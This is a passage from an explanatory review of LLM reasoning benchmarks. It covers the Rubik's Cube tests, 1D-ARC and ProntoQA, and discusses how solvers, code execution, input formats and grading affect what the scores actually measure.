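4. carrying out a plan of several turns and recovering from mistakes;
5. finding and correcting one's own errors.

Anand and Shareghi tested seven models on the same scrambled cubes with identical prompts. Some models reconstructed the faces well but were bad at choosing turns or carrying out plans, so reading the cube correctly is not enough to solve it. Accuracy fell sharply as the cubes became more scrambled, and models that had strayed from a solution rarely recovered. The strongest closed model scored highest on both reading and solving, while open-weight models scored close to chance on the hardest settings.

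### The full cube, with and without a solver

The second benchmark, by Gao and colleagues, uses the full 3×3×3 cube and gives the model one of four views. The easiest is a string of 54 letters, one for each sticker. The next is a picture of the cube unfolded flat. The two hardest show either one face at a time or the three faces that meet at one corner, and the model has to change its viewpoint to get the rest.

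A cube's difficulty is the number of turns in its shortest solution. "Short" cubes need one to four turns, and "long" cubes need 8, 12, 16 or 20. There are five cubes at each level, so each percentage below is out of 20 cubes. The model has 20 steps and 30 minutes. In each step it can write and run a Python program, which can turn the cube any number of times.

In a second version of the test, the model can also use a solver, a conventional program that returns a solution for any cube given in the correct format. The table gives GPT-5's results with the more convenient of two solvers, which accepts the cube in the benchmark's own format.

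| What GPT-5 (2025) saw | Short, no solver | Long, no solver | Short, with solver | Long, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 75% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Unfolded picture | 20% | 0% | 95% | 80% |
| One face at a time | 40% | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| One corner at a time | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No model solved a long cube without the solver. On short text cubes, the next best models, Grok-4 and gpt-oss-120b, reached 20%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10% and Claude Sonnet 4 5%. With the solver, Gemini and Claude solved every text cube, short or long.

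These results show fairly clearly that the models' difficulty with text cubes was finding the turns, since with the solver they only had to pass on a string of letters and carry out the turns it returned. The solver made no difference for the corner view because the models could not reconstruct the cube.

The other solver requires the model to reorder the 54 letters, which Gao and colleagues use as a test of spatial understanding. GPT-5 solved 95% of the text cubes this way. In one case they describe, its first attempts at reordering failed, so it wrote a program to try the 4,096 ways of rotating the six faces until one gave a possible cube. That is a sensible method, but it replaces spatial understanding with trial and error.

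### What the code did

GPT-5 solved 75% of the short text cubes, also largely by trial and error. Its programs made an average of 85,869 turns per cube. A small neural network that Gao and colleagues trained on the puzzle solved the same share with about five turns per cube.

When Gao and colleagues took away the ability to run programs, GPT-5's score fell from 75% to 25%. Grok-4, which had made fewer than four turns per cube even when it could use code, rose from 20% to 30%, a difference of only two cubes. GPT-5's large lead thus depended on writing search programs. A model that could solve only the one-turn cubes would also score 25%, because these make up five of the 20.

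Gao and colleagues read the zeros on long cubes as direct evidence that models fail at "long-horizon state tracking", keeping an accurate picture of the cube in mind over many turns. But when GPT-5 searched with a program, the computer kept track of the cube. A more likely cause is the size of the search. The full cube has 18 possible turns, and a program that avoids turning the same face twice running has these numbers of sequences to try:

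| Turns | Sequences |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18 × 15³ = 60,750 |
| 8 | 18 × 15⁷ ≈ 3.1 billion |

A program can try every sequence of turns when a cube needs only a few, but this becomes impractical when it needs many. Since the benchmark has no cubes that need five, six or seven turns, its results can't show whether performance drops suddenly or declines in step with the size of the search.

A better program could still have solved the cubes that need eight turns. It would search four turns forward from the scrambled cube and four turns backward from the solved one, about 60,000 sequences in each direction, and look for a position that appears in both. GPT-5 tried such a search on one cube but did not prune it well enough. These models therefore failed on eight-turn cubes at least partly because their programs were inadequate.

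Gao and colleagues describe GPT-5 solving a text cube that they list as needing eight turns, but they also report that no model solved any such cube. GPT-5's solution had only four turns, so the cube must have been an easier one with the wrong label.

The zeros also come from 2025 models. GPT-5 came out in August of that year, and models have become much better at programming since. A 2026 model with the same tools would probably do better on long cubes, because good methods for solving them by computer are public and well documented. Newer models already do well on other spatial questions. In Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, a test of 80 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 93.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88.8%. These scores don't show whether the models could solve a cube without code.

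### A remembered method

People who can solve a Rubik's Cube usually learn a method that always works, like the recipe for BlocksWorld, rather than search for the shortest solution. In the beginner's method that Gao and colleagues describe, the solver forms a cross on the bottom layer, adds the corners, completes the middle layer and then arranges the top layer in four further stages. Each stage has fixed sequences of turns to memorise. The method takes more turns than the shortest solution, but the solver only has to recognise the current pattern, not plan ahead.

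Models' training data almost certainly includes many descriptions of this beginner's method. The method is of little use on the Pocket Cube test, because the prompt allows at most 11 turns and the method usually takes more. Gao and colleagues set no such limit, so a model could in principle solve all of their cubes with a memorized method.

In one case, after its searches had failed, gpt-oss-120b tried to solve the cube in stages. It listed the stages correctly and wrote a program to carry them out. To find an edge piece, the program needed the pairs of letters in the cube's string that belong to the same piece, and the model got some of these pairs wrong. It identified the problem and tried to correct it, but still failed. This is a better candidate for a spatial error than a search that runs out of time, because the model described the method correctly but could not connect it to the cube's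 layout.

### Does a text cube test spatial reasoning at all?

In a computer, a turn is a fixed rearrangement of a list. On the full cube, the move R always takes the letters from the same positions and puts them in the same new positions. A solver that has these rearrangements can do everything else without representing the list as a solid object.

GPT-5 did this in the four-turn case above. It first assumed how the faces were oriented, and got some wrong. It then scrambled the cube several times at random and recorded the 54 letters before and after each kind of turn. By comparing these records, it worked out where each turn moves every position. Its program could then simulate the cube perfectly without the model having to reason about the geometry.

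A model has more difficulty avoiding geometry when it has no code or cube to experiment on. Ding and colleagues' prompt shows the effect of each turn only on a solved cube. R moves a column of two 0s from the upper face to the back, but the example doesn't show whether the column keeps its order or reverses, because both stickers are 0. Nor does it show how the stickers on the turned face rotate, because they all have the same colour. A model has to supply these details from what it knows about real cubes or by picturing the turn, so this version of the text cube requires some spatial knowledge, along with careful tracking and search.

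The label "spatial reasoning" therefore fits some versions of the test better than others. Even the name varies: the listing of *CubeBench* for the ICLR 2026 conference has "physical intelligence" in the title where another version has "spatial reasoning". How much help the model gets matters more than the label:

| Set-up | Cube | Who works out the result of a turn | Who chooses the turns | Solved |
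|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 2×2×2 | the model | the model | 1.09% |
| Trained Llama 3 8B | 2×2×2 | a simulator | the model | 10.87% (any of ten) |
| GPT-4 with search and three revisions | 2×2×2 | the search program | mostly the search program | 83.61% |
| GPT-5 with code, short text cubes | 3×3×3 | the simulator or the model's program | the model's program | 75% |
| GPT-5 with a solver, text cubes | 3×3×3 | the solver | the solver | 100% |

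Disguising the cube could help show whether a model relies on its geometry. Researchers could put the stickers in an arbitrary but fixed order, remove the names of the faces and give the model a complete list of where each turn moves every sticker. As in Mystery BlocksWorld, the solutions would stay the same, but nothing in the text would suggest a solid object. A model that did equally well on both versions would not need the geometry, but a worse score on the disguised version could come from either the loss of geometry or the difficulty of using longer rules.

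Even a test that uses pictures may not measure spatial reasoning. Gao and colleagues showed GPT-5 cubes a few turns from solved, one corner at a time. When they also told it after each turn how many more stickers were in the right place, its score rose from 5% to 50%. They found that models could use such feedback to guide a search without interpreting the picture. When GPT-5 had the solver but no such feedback, it had to reconstruct the cube from its corner views, and it solved none of the 40 cubes.

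## What does 1D-ARC measure about abstraction?

In 1D-ARC, the model has to find a rule from examples alone, rather than use rules stated in the prompt as it does in BlocksWorld, the Game of 24 and the Rubik's Cube. 1D-ARC is a simplified form of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to compare how machines and people learn from a few examples.

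An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In one task, grey shapes turn green, red or blue depending on whether they have two, three or four cells. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet designed the tasks to require only a few basic ideas that psychologists consider innate, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

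*LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapted such rules to grids with a single row. The resulting benchmark, 1D-ARC, has 900 tasks, 50 for each of 18 types of rule. Each task has three examples and one new row.

### Two tasks in full

Researchers usually write the colours as digits, with 0 for the black background. These two tasks appear in Mesnage, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Inductive Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*:

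| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0333000 → 0003330 | 0666600600666000 → 0555500300333000 |
| Example 2 | 2220000 → 0022200 | 0006600666660000 → 0005500333330000 |
| Example 3 | 3330000 → 0033300 | 0006660660666600 → 0003330550555500 |
| New row | 4440000 | 0006666006660066 |
| Correct answer | 0044400 | 0005555003330055 |

In the easier task, the bar moves two cells to the right. In the harder one, bars with an even number of cells turn into 5s and bars with an odd number turn into 3s. The solver has to identify the separate bars, count their cells and notice that the new number depends on whether the count is odd or even, not on the bar's position.

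### Why the grids became rows

Xu and colleagues first tried GPT-4 on 50 ordinary ARC tasks. They chose easy ones, meaning tasks that ARGA, a search program by some of the same researchers, had already solved with only 15 operations. GPT-4 solved 13 of the 50, and an early version that accepted images solved only two.

They suspected that the text format was the cause. A grid becomes text one row at a time, so a horizontal bar stays together as a run of identical words, but a vertical bar is split across several lines, with one cell in each. GPT-4 might not recognise those scattered cells as one object.

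To test this, they made horizontal and vertical versions of three kinds of task by rotating the grids. They also ran each version with the grid replaced by a list of objects from ARGA, which gave each object's colour, size and coordinates. The table shows how many of 50 tasks GPT-4 solved.

| Task | Grid, horizontal | Grid, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
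| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

Rotating a grid changes neither the number of cells nor the underlying rule, so the sharp drop in performance must come from the order of the cells in the text. GPT-4 may still have recognized the objects, because a vertical bar is also harder to write. The model has to put the right word in the right place on several lines. The object list removes both difficulties at once. To separate them, a test could give GPT-4 the grid and ask only which objects it contains.

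### What the object list changed

The 1D-ARC results also suggest that splitting objects across lines was only part of the problem. A bar in a single row can't be split this way, yet GPT-4 solved only 374 of the 900 tasks (42%). With the object list, it solved 757 (84%).

| Type of rule (50 tasks each) | GPT-4, row as text | GPT-4, object list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 2 | 13 | 50 | +37 |
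| Move 3 | 12 | 49 | +37 |
| Move 2 towards | 17 | 50 | +33 |
| Padded fill | 13 | 44 | +31 |
| Denoise | 18 | 48 | +30 |
| Pattern copy, multicolour | 19 | 47 | +28 |
| Pattern copy | 18 | 45 | +27 |
| Move until contact | 11 | 37 | +26 |
| Recolour by size | 14 | 40 | +26 |
| Hollow | 28 | 48 | +20 |
| Denoise, multicolour | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| Recolour by size comparison | 10 | 28 | +18 |
| Move 1 | 33 | 50 | +17 |
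| Fill | 33 | 49 | +16 |
| Flip | 35 | 50 | +15 |
| Mirror | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Scaling | 44 | 46 | +2 |
| Recolour by odd or even | 16 | 13 | −3 |

GPT-4 solved 33 tasks in which a bar moves one cell, but only 13 in which it moves two. A solver that had grasped the idea of moving a bar a fixed distance should do about equally well on both. With the object list, where moving a bar only means adding to its coordinates, GPT-4 solved 50 of each. Many of the original failures were therefore probably mistakes in counting and copying cells that had little to do with finding the rule.

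GPT-4's failures on the odd-or-even tasks look much more like failures of abstraction. The object list already gives the size of every bar, so GPT-4 no longer had to count, and it still solved only 13 of 50.

ARGA also did part of the abstraction itself. It can divide a picture into objects in several ways, and for each task Xu and colleagues used the division that ARGA selected as best for finding the solution. ARGA had already solved all 50 of the ARC tasks, which favoured its object lists. The lists raised the number of these tasks GPT-4 solved from 13 to 23, and the number it solved of all 400 ARC training tasks from 81 to 97. If the 400 include the 50, as seems likely, the other 350 account for only six of the 16 extra solutions.

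### Writing a row, writing a program or choosing operations

Models can also answer with a program that turns any input row into an output row. This is appealing in a test of abstraction because a program is a general rule that researchers can read and run on other rows.

Mesnage and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write Python programs for all 900 tasks. It solved 25.11% with chain of thought and five attempts, compared with 42% when it had written the rows directly in a single attempt. It solved none of the mirror or pattern-copying tasks, though in the earlier study it wrote the correct row for 47 of those 150 tasks. GPT-4 could apparently continue some patterns that it could not turn into code.

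The notation may explain part of the gap. Mesnage and colleagues wrote each row as an unbroken string of digits, which a model may read in chunks such as "000" and "333". GPT-3.5 solved 45 tasks rather than 14 when they separated the digits.

Yu and colleagues supplied the model with ready-made transformations, so it didn't have to think of the possible kinds of change or write out the new row correctly, as the original task requires. During training, the model also received a larger reward for each transformation that brought the example rows closer to their correct outputs.

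| What the model did (2025) | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | Llama 3 8B | 10.37% |
| Used chain of thought | Llama 3 8B | 39.51% |
| Used chain of thought | GPT-4o | 40.00% |
| Wrote a program | Llama 3 8B | 0.74% |
| Stated rules in words, then wrote a program | Llama 3 8B | 1.48% |
| Chose transformations, after training | Llama 3 8B | 50.37% |

Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of 20 answers was right, and their 15 training problems used the same three types of rule as the test problems. A solver that knew the three types could try each one on a problem's examples and keep the one that fits, without any abstraction.

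In 2023, GPT-4 solved 43% or 51% of tasks of the same types, depending on which of the two denoising types Yu and colleagues used. It had one attempt per task and wrote the rows itself. The trained model's 50.37% is an improvement for Llama 3 8B, but not an advance on 1D-ARC as a whole.

### Eighteen rules can be learned as a list

A conventional program can do well on 1D-ARC if its designers give it the right operations. The solver in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) scored 83.1%, about the same as GPT-4 with an object list. It reliably solved tasks that involved recolouring, moving and filling, which were among its operations, but did badly on tasks that involved flipping and mirroring, which it had no operations for.

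A solver can therefore score above 80% without discovering any new kind of rule. A language model could learn the same list of rules from training examples. Generating new rows would not prevent this, because they would follow the same 18 rules.

Yang, Li and Wang (2026) show in *DiARC* how narrow such learning can be. They trained three small models on tasks of this kind, partly by showing them wrong outputs to reject, and tested them on several benchmarks. The original ARC is now called ARC-AGI-1.

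| Model after training | ARC-AGI-1 | 1D-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 97.00% | 45.95% |
| Minitron 8B | 72.38% | 58.82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.50% | 52.39% |

Qwen3 scored highest of the models on the two-dimensional tasks but lowest on the single rows, which are supposed to be easier. Scoring could explain part of the 51-point gap, because ARC-AGI-1 allows two answers for each new grid and 1D-ARC allows only one, but it can hardly explain all of it. Qwen3 probably learned a great deal about the kinds of grid in its training data, and less about inferring rules in general.

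A stricter test would train a model on some rule types and evaluate it on others. Xu and colleagues also built their generators so that researchers can chain rules, for example by moving a bar and then changing its colour. Unfamiliar combinations would be harder to solve from a memorised list.

### Reasoning models and the newer ARC tests

The 1D-ARC scores above come from older or small models. The closest evidence for reasoning models comes from other collections. The one-dimensional tasks in Stojanovski and colleagues' library have rows of 10 to 30 cells in the easy setting and 25 to 50 in the hard one. In May 2025, they listed ARC among the categories on which leading models scored low, although the best of those models, o3-mini, averaged 63.5% across the hard versions of all the library's puzzles.

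Training on other puzzles also did not help with ARC. After training on algebra, a small Qwen model's ARC score fell from 6.5% to 4.2%, and training on games had almost the same effect. By contrast, training on algorithmic tasks more than doubled the model's algebra score.

Scores on two-dimensional ARC have risen much faster. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with little reasoning and 88% with much more. People average about 64% on the public evaluation tasks. Yang and colleagues' small model scores 97%, so ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish between strong systems.

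ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but has harder rules. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues listed scores of 29.2% for GPT-5.4 and 33.06% for their own trained Qwen3, compared with 60% for a human panel. Models available in December 2026 may score higher, because none of those listed is from the second half of the year and, as o3's results showed, scores depend heavily on how long a model is allowed to reason. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the example grids with small interactive games whose rules and goal the player has to discover by acting. It tests exploration as well as abstraction, so its scores are not comparable with those on 1D-ARC.

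### Right outputs from unintended rules

A correct answer may not come from the rule the designers intended. In the odd-or-even task above, the new row has bars of four, three and two cells, and the examples contain bars of all three lengths. A solver could copy the colour for each length from the examples without noticing odd and even. Testing a length that isn't in the examples, such as six cells, would distinguish the two methods.

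GPT-4 used a similar shortcut in a task where a bar moves one cell. Its program put a 0 at the front of the row and deleted the last digit, which shifts the entire row. The result is the same as moving the bar as long as nothing else in the row has to stay still.

Researchers can check for this by asking the model to explain its answer. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 13 ARC tasks but explained only three correctly. It explained three others wrongly and gave no explanation for the remaining seven. With the object list, it explained 20 of 23 correctly. The marking seems to have been lenient, however, since Xu and colleagues accepted both "1 row down" and "1 pixel to the right" for the same task.

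Beger and colleagues did this more systematically with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple two-dimensional problems built around ideas such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the output and the rule, then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

In one problem, the input is a row of colours and the output is the colour in the middle. When the colours were written as digits, o3 gave that rule. Claude's rule was instead to find the least frequent digits, sort them and take the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and produced the right output, but it treated the arbitrary digit for each colour as a quantity.

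About 27% of o3's correct outputs came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because Beger and colleagues could not classify 19% of people's rules. Excluding those rules raises the figure to about 9%. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models saw digits, which make numerical shortcuts easier. The models might have used fewer shortcuts if the text had contained no numbers.

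A small follow-up experiment with GPT-5.2 replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". The model's scores on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%, and on ARC-AGI-2 from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits. But the symbols may simply be harder to read, as may the random names in Mystery BlocksWorld.

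Accuracy can also understate how often a model understands the rule. When o3 worked from images, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the problems but produced the right output for only 29.2%.

Another check is to have the model write a program, which a researcher can run on the examples as well as the new grid. In *From Reasoning to Generalization* (2025), o3-mini wrote programs for 400 ARC tasks. The programs fitted the examples in 35.50% of tasks, but both fitted the examples and produced the correct new output in only 29.25%. In another 1.5%, the program produced the correct new output without fitting the examples.

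The simplest remedy is to test each rule on more than one input. 1D-ARC has only one new row per task, so a model can get full marks with a shortcut that happens to work on that row. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new two-dimensional tasks, each with three examples and ten new inputs. The best of the open-weight models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the outputs right. It solved at least one input in 93.21% of the tasks but all ten in only 23.17%.

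If Qwen's mistakes had been random, it would have solved all ten inputs in only about 1% of tasks. It therefore seems to have found a reliable rule for some tasks and only a partial one for many others. However, differences in how hard the grids are to write out would produce a similar pattern.

Many wrong rules can also fit three examples. Mondorf and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 18 million parameters, on the examples alone. With three examples per task, it solved all ten inputs in 2% of tasks. With 24 examples, it did so in 58.3% of tasks, more than any of the large models did with three.

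Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen's internal activity for signs of abstraction. Tasks with the same operation, such as moving or recolouring, produced more similar activity than tasks with different operations in 73.4% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. For tasks that shared a broader concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%. They caution that they have not shown that Qwen uses this grouping to find its answers. But the result fits what 1D-ARC is best suited to test, since nearly all of its 18 task types are operations. A high score may show that a model can recognise a familiar operation in a new row, which is a more limited ability than working out an unfamiliar one.

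## What does ProntoQA measure, and does a right answer mean a right proof?

In ProntoQA the prompt states every rule, unlike in 1D-ARC, and the model has to link the right ones together to reach a conclusion. A short problem of this kind reads: "Every wumpus is a tumpus. Every wumpus is a yumpus. Every tumpus is a rompus. Max is a wumpus. True or false: Max is a rompus." The made-up words keep the model from answering out of general knowledge. The proof takes two steps:

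| Step | Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| given | | Max is a wumpus |
| 1 | every wumpus is a tumpus | Max is a tumpus |
| 2 | every tumpus is a rompus | Max is a rompus |

Both steps use the same rule of logic, *modus ponens*. If everything that is *f* is also *g*, and *a* is *f*, then *a* is *g*. In symbols, ∀*x* (*f*(*x*) → *g*(*x*)) and *f*(*a*) imply *g*(*a*).

The solver could also start by concluding that Max is a yumpus. That step is equally correct, but no rule applies to yumpuses, so the solver has to return to "Max is a wumpus" and use the other rule. A model that gets stuck there can still guess "true" and be right, which is why some researchers grade the proof as well as the answer.

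### How the generator builds a problem

Saparov and He generate each problem from what they call an ontology, a single chain of 3 to 10 categories in which each belongs to the next, such as cats, carnivores and mammals. Categories can have properties, such as not being herbivorous. A program places an individual in a random category and moves up the chain for the required number of steps, ending at a category or a property. Templates then turn the rules, the question and the reference proof into English.

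The categories in the original test form a single chain, so no category belongs directly to two others the way wumpuses do in the example above. The solver chooses between using a category's property and moving to the next category up. In the earlier example of Fae the cat, the solver has to stop at "carnivore" and use its property instead of going on to "mammal".

The researchers varied the number of steps (one, three or five), the order of the rules (the order in which the proof uses them, or the reverse), and the kind of category system. "True" systems match the real world, "false" ones use real words in random relations, such as "all mammals are cats", and "fictional" ones use invented words.

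The first version of the generator had a loophole. When the question was whether Sally is a vertebrate, only one sentence in the prompt mentioned vertebrates, so the model could answer by checking whether that sentence contained "not". InstructGPT answered such problems almost perfectly. Saparov and He therefore added a sentence with the opposite claim about an unrelated category, such as "every insect is not a vertebrate".

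### Turning sentences back into logic

Because the sentences follow a simple grammar, a program can also translate the model's written reasoning back into logic. For each sentence, it checks whether the claim follows from the rules and the earlier conclusions, and whether it belongs to the reference proof. If the goal is to show that Fae is not herbivorous, the program would classify these steps as follows:

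| What the model writes | Classification |
|---|---|
| Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore | correct single step |
| Fae is a cat, so Fae is not herbivorous | correct, but skips a step |
| Every cat is not herbivorous | correct, but merges two rules into a new one |
| Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is a mammal | valid but misleading |
| Every carnivore is a cat | invalid |

A proof counts as correct if acceptable steps connect the starting facts to the conclusion, even if the text also contains detours or false statements. The strictest score accepts only single steps, and the most lenient also accepts skipped steps and merged rules. Any sentence the program can't parse counts as an incorrect step.

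Across 48 experiments, answer accuracy tracked the most lenient proof score closely but the strictest one poorly. Saparov and He concluded that answer accuracy was a reasonable measure of reasoning, and that strict marking could underrate a model that merely skips obvious steps.

### Why "greedy"?

In September 2022 they tested several versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, with eight worked examples in each prompt and 400 problems per setting. Only the most capable version of InstructGPT did better than chance, so the main results are for that model.

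The model's individual deductions were mostly sound. On five-step problems with invented words, 93.2% of its steps followed directly from the rules, 2.4% followed if merged rules were allowed, and 5.9% were invalid. (These add up to 101.5%, so at least one must be slightly off.) But when the rules were in reverse order, only 54.5% of its five-step proofs were correct, even by the most lenient score. Saparov and He describe this as chance level, which would be fair for true-or-false answers but not for proofs, because random steps would almost never produce a correct five-step proof.

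In the incorrect proofs, the first step that differed from the reference proof was usually valid but misleading. One problem said that Alex is a zumpus and asked whether Alex is hot. The reference proof runs through tumpus, wumpus, impus and dumpus, and dumpuses are not hot. InstructGPT correctly reached "Alex is a dumpus", but then continued through further categories. When it ran out of rules, it made one up, "numpuses are jompuses", which led back to zumpus. It concluded that Alex is feisty and answered "true".

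In computer science, a *greedy* method takes whatever looks best at each step without considering where it leads, and InstructGPT behaved much like this. It sometimes got back to the right path after a misleading step, but the longer it had been away, the less likely it was to return.

The model also used greedy decoding, writing its most likely next word each time, which could have caused the problem by itself. Saparov and He checked this on 100 five-step problems by sampling 40 proofs for each and choosing the one with the highest overall probability under the model. The score was 56%, almost unchanged. On the problems it got wrong, the model gave the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one, so more samples could not help.

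Another possible cause was that the worked examples never showed a wrong branch. The researchers replaced them with examples in which the solver takes a wrong branch, goes back and tries another. The model then scored 55%. Neither change helped on this test, but 100 problems are too few to rule out a modest improvement.

InstructGPT did much better when the categories matched the real world, and with those categories, going from three steps to five did not lower its score. It could use what it already knew to fill in or skip steps. False categories were slightly harder for it than invented ones. As with Mystery BlocksWorld, familiar words can therefore raise a score without any improvement in reasoning from the stated rules.

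### Right answers with wrong proofs

Yu and colleagues found a much larger gap between right answers and right proofs. They trained Llama 3 8B on 50 problems about animals, then tested it on new animal problems and on problems about kinds of numbers. Their comparison includes STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions.

| Model and method (2025) | Animals: right answers | Animals: right proofs | Numbers: right answers | Numbers: right proofs |
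|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, chain of thought | 52.2% | 35.4% | 43.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Tree of Thoughts | 49.8% | 32.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Llama 3 8B, RAP | 50.7% | 39.5% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 89.0% | 47.8% | 62.9% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with STaR | 88.9% | 54.0% | 50.1% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with Yu and colleagues' method | 88.7% | 54.6% | 63.1% | 28.9% |

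Untrained Llama's proof score suggests that it was not guessing, even though its 52.2% answer score is close to chance. If every correct proof came with a right answer, Llama was right on only about 26% of the remaining problems (16.8 out of 64.6 percentage points), compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Many of its proofs probably broke off or ended in a claim that did not settle the question.

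GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern, giving the right answer in about 79% of the cases where its proof counted as wrong (41.2 out of 52.2 percentage points). It must have been doing something better than guessing, and there are at least two good explanations.

A model that answers correctly may have used general knowledge. Yu and colleagues' examples involve real animals, and many of the facts are true. In one, the model has to work out that Wren, a painted lady butterfly, is not bony, which it could do without using any of the rules.

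The scoring may also have rejected sound proofs. Yu and colleagues calculate both scores by matching strings, and their prompt tells the model to copy each fact word for word. This would probably reject "all insects are arthropods" where the prompt has "every insect is an arthropod". They also say a correct proof must contain no shortcuts, so a skipped step probably counts as an error, though Saparov and He's lenient score would accept it.

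If GPT-4o had guessed whenever its proof was wrong, a score of 89% would mean that about 78% of its proofs were sound. This is a rough illustration, because general knowledge would lower the figure. The 47.8% is best read as the share of proofs that matched the expected text, which could be well below the share that were logically correct.

The same caution applies to the trained models, because Yu and colleagues rewarded Llama for each step on the reference path, which taught it the format as well as the reasoning. Its lead over GPT-4o on proofs may come partly from copying that format better. Its proof score also fell from 54.6% to 28.9% when the subject changed from animals to numbers, although the logic was the same.

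It is also not entirely clear how they combined the 32 answers they collected for each problem. On their other puzzles, one right answer out of several is enough. They presumably didn't use that rule here, since 32 guesses at a true-or-false question would almost always include a right one.

More careful marking takes a lot of work. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, point out that a strict parser can fail to read a good proof and mark it as wrong. They wrote 118 search patterns to recognise different wordings of the same fact or rule, and read 835 responses themselves. They then checked whether each response contained all the necessary steps, and whether the steps came in the order the prompt requested.

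### From GPT-4 to the reasoning models

McGinness and Baumgartner tested leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on 300 problems of one to three steps, with false categories and distracting sentences.

Without special instructions, the 2023 models usually wrote just "True" or "False" and did worst. Most of the 2024 models wrote out their reasoning without being asked. But they were significantly better than GPT-4 only when the prompt contained no worked example or strategy, so most of that year's progress seems to have come from writing out the steps by default. Of the 2025 reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect. McGinness and Baumgartner also looked for signs that the models had seen the problems in training, and found them only for one small model, Falcon3 10B.

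In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) used 500 five-step problems with invented words, the setting in which InstructGPT had struggled in the original test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 answered every problem correctly in each of three runs, with no worked examples.

Wang and colleagues graded only the answers, but a perfect score is much stronger evidence than a score of 89%. A model that guessed on even 2% of the 500 problems would get about five wrong. These models must have had some reliable way of finding the answer, and the distracting sentence rules out the simplest shortcut. But we can't tell from a perfect score whether each written proof was complete or whether the models could handle harder logic. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones can't score higher on this test.

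### Leaving the deduction to a solver

A model can also translate the problem into formal logic and leave the deduction to a conventional program, much as it can pass a BlocksWorld problem in PDDL to a planner. For the problem about Max, the translation would be:

- ∀*x* (wumpus(*x*) → tumpus(*x*))
- ∀*x* (wumpus(*x*) → yumpus(*x*))
- ∀*x* (tumpus(*x*) → rompus(*x*))
- wumpus(Max)
- question: rompus(Max)

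A logic solver such as Z3 then checks whether the statement follows. Its deductions are sound, so any mistake must come from the translation.

McGinness and Baumgartner did this with three models of at most 15 billion parameters and reached nearly perfect scores, using about 20% of the computation DeepSeek-R1 needed. They also used the solver, Z3, to detect bad translations. If Z3 returned the same result for the statement and its negation, the model had to correct its translation. Z3 solved each problem in at most 10 milliseconds.

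Wang and colleagues allowed only one translation and no corrections. If the solver could not read it, the program picked an answer at random.

| Model | Chain of thought | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.6% | 97.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.6% | 59.0% |

The solver made no difference to the strongest models and hurt two of the three weaker ones. GPT-5-nano could evidently do the reasoning but not write it in the required notation. A low score with a solver is therefore a poor measure of a model's ability to deduce.

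The solver helped more on longer problems. Wang and colleagues generated a separate set of problems with more varied rules, including ones that use "and" and "or", and added "uncertain" as a third possible answer.

| Steps needed | Chain of thought | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

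The 59.3% in the last row overstates how well the models reason with chain of thought. When the right answer was "uncertain", the models gave it 94.1% of the time, but they recognised only 42.7% of the true statements and 29.4% of the false ones. A model that answers "uncertain" when it fails to find a proof is right whenever no proof exists. The solver results had a smaller imbalance in the same direction, with 58.3% of true statements and 56.5% of false ones recognised.

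The problems may also favour the solver, because Wang and colleagues built them from formal logic. They say that the solver's advantage here is an upper bound.

### What makes ProntoQA easy

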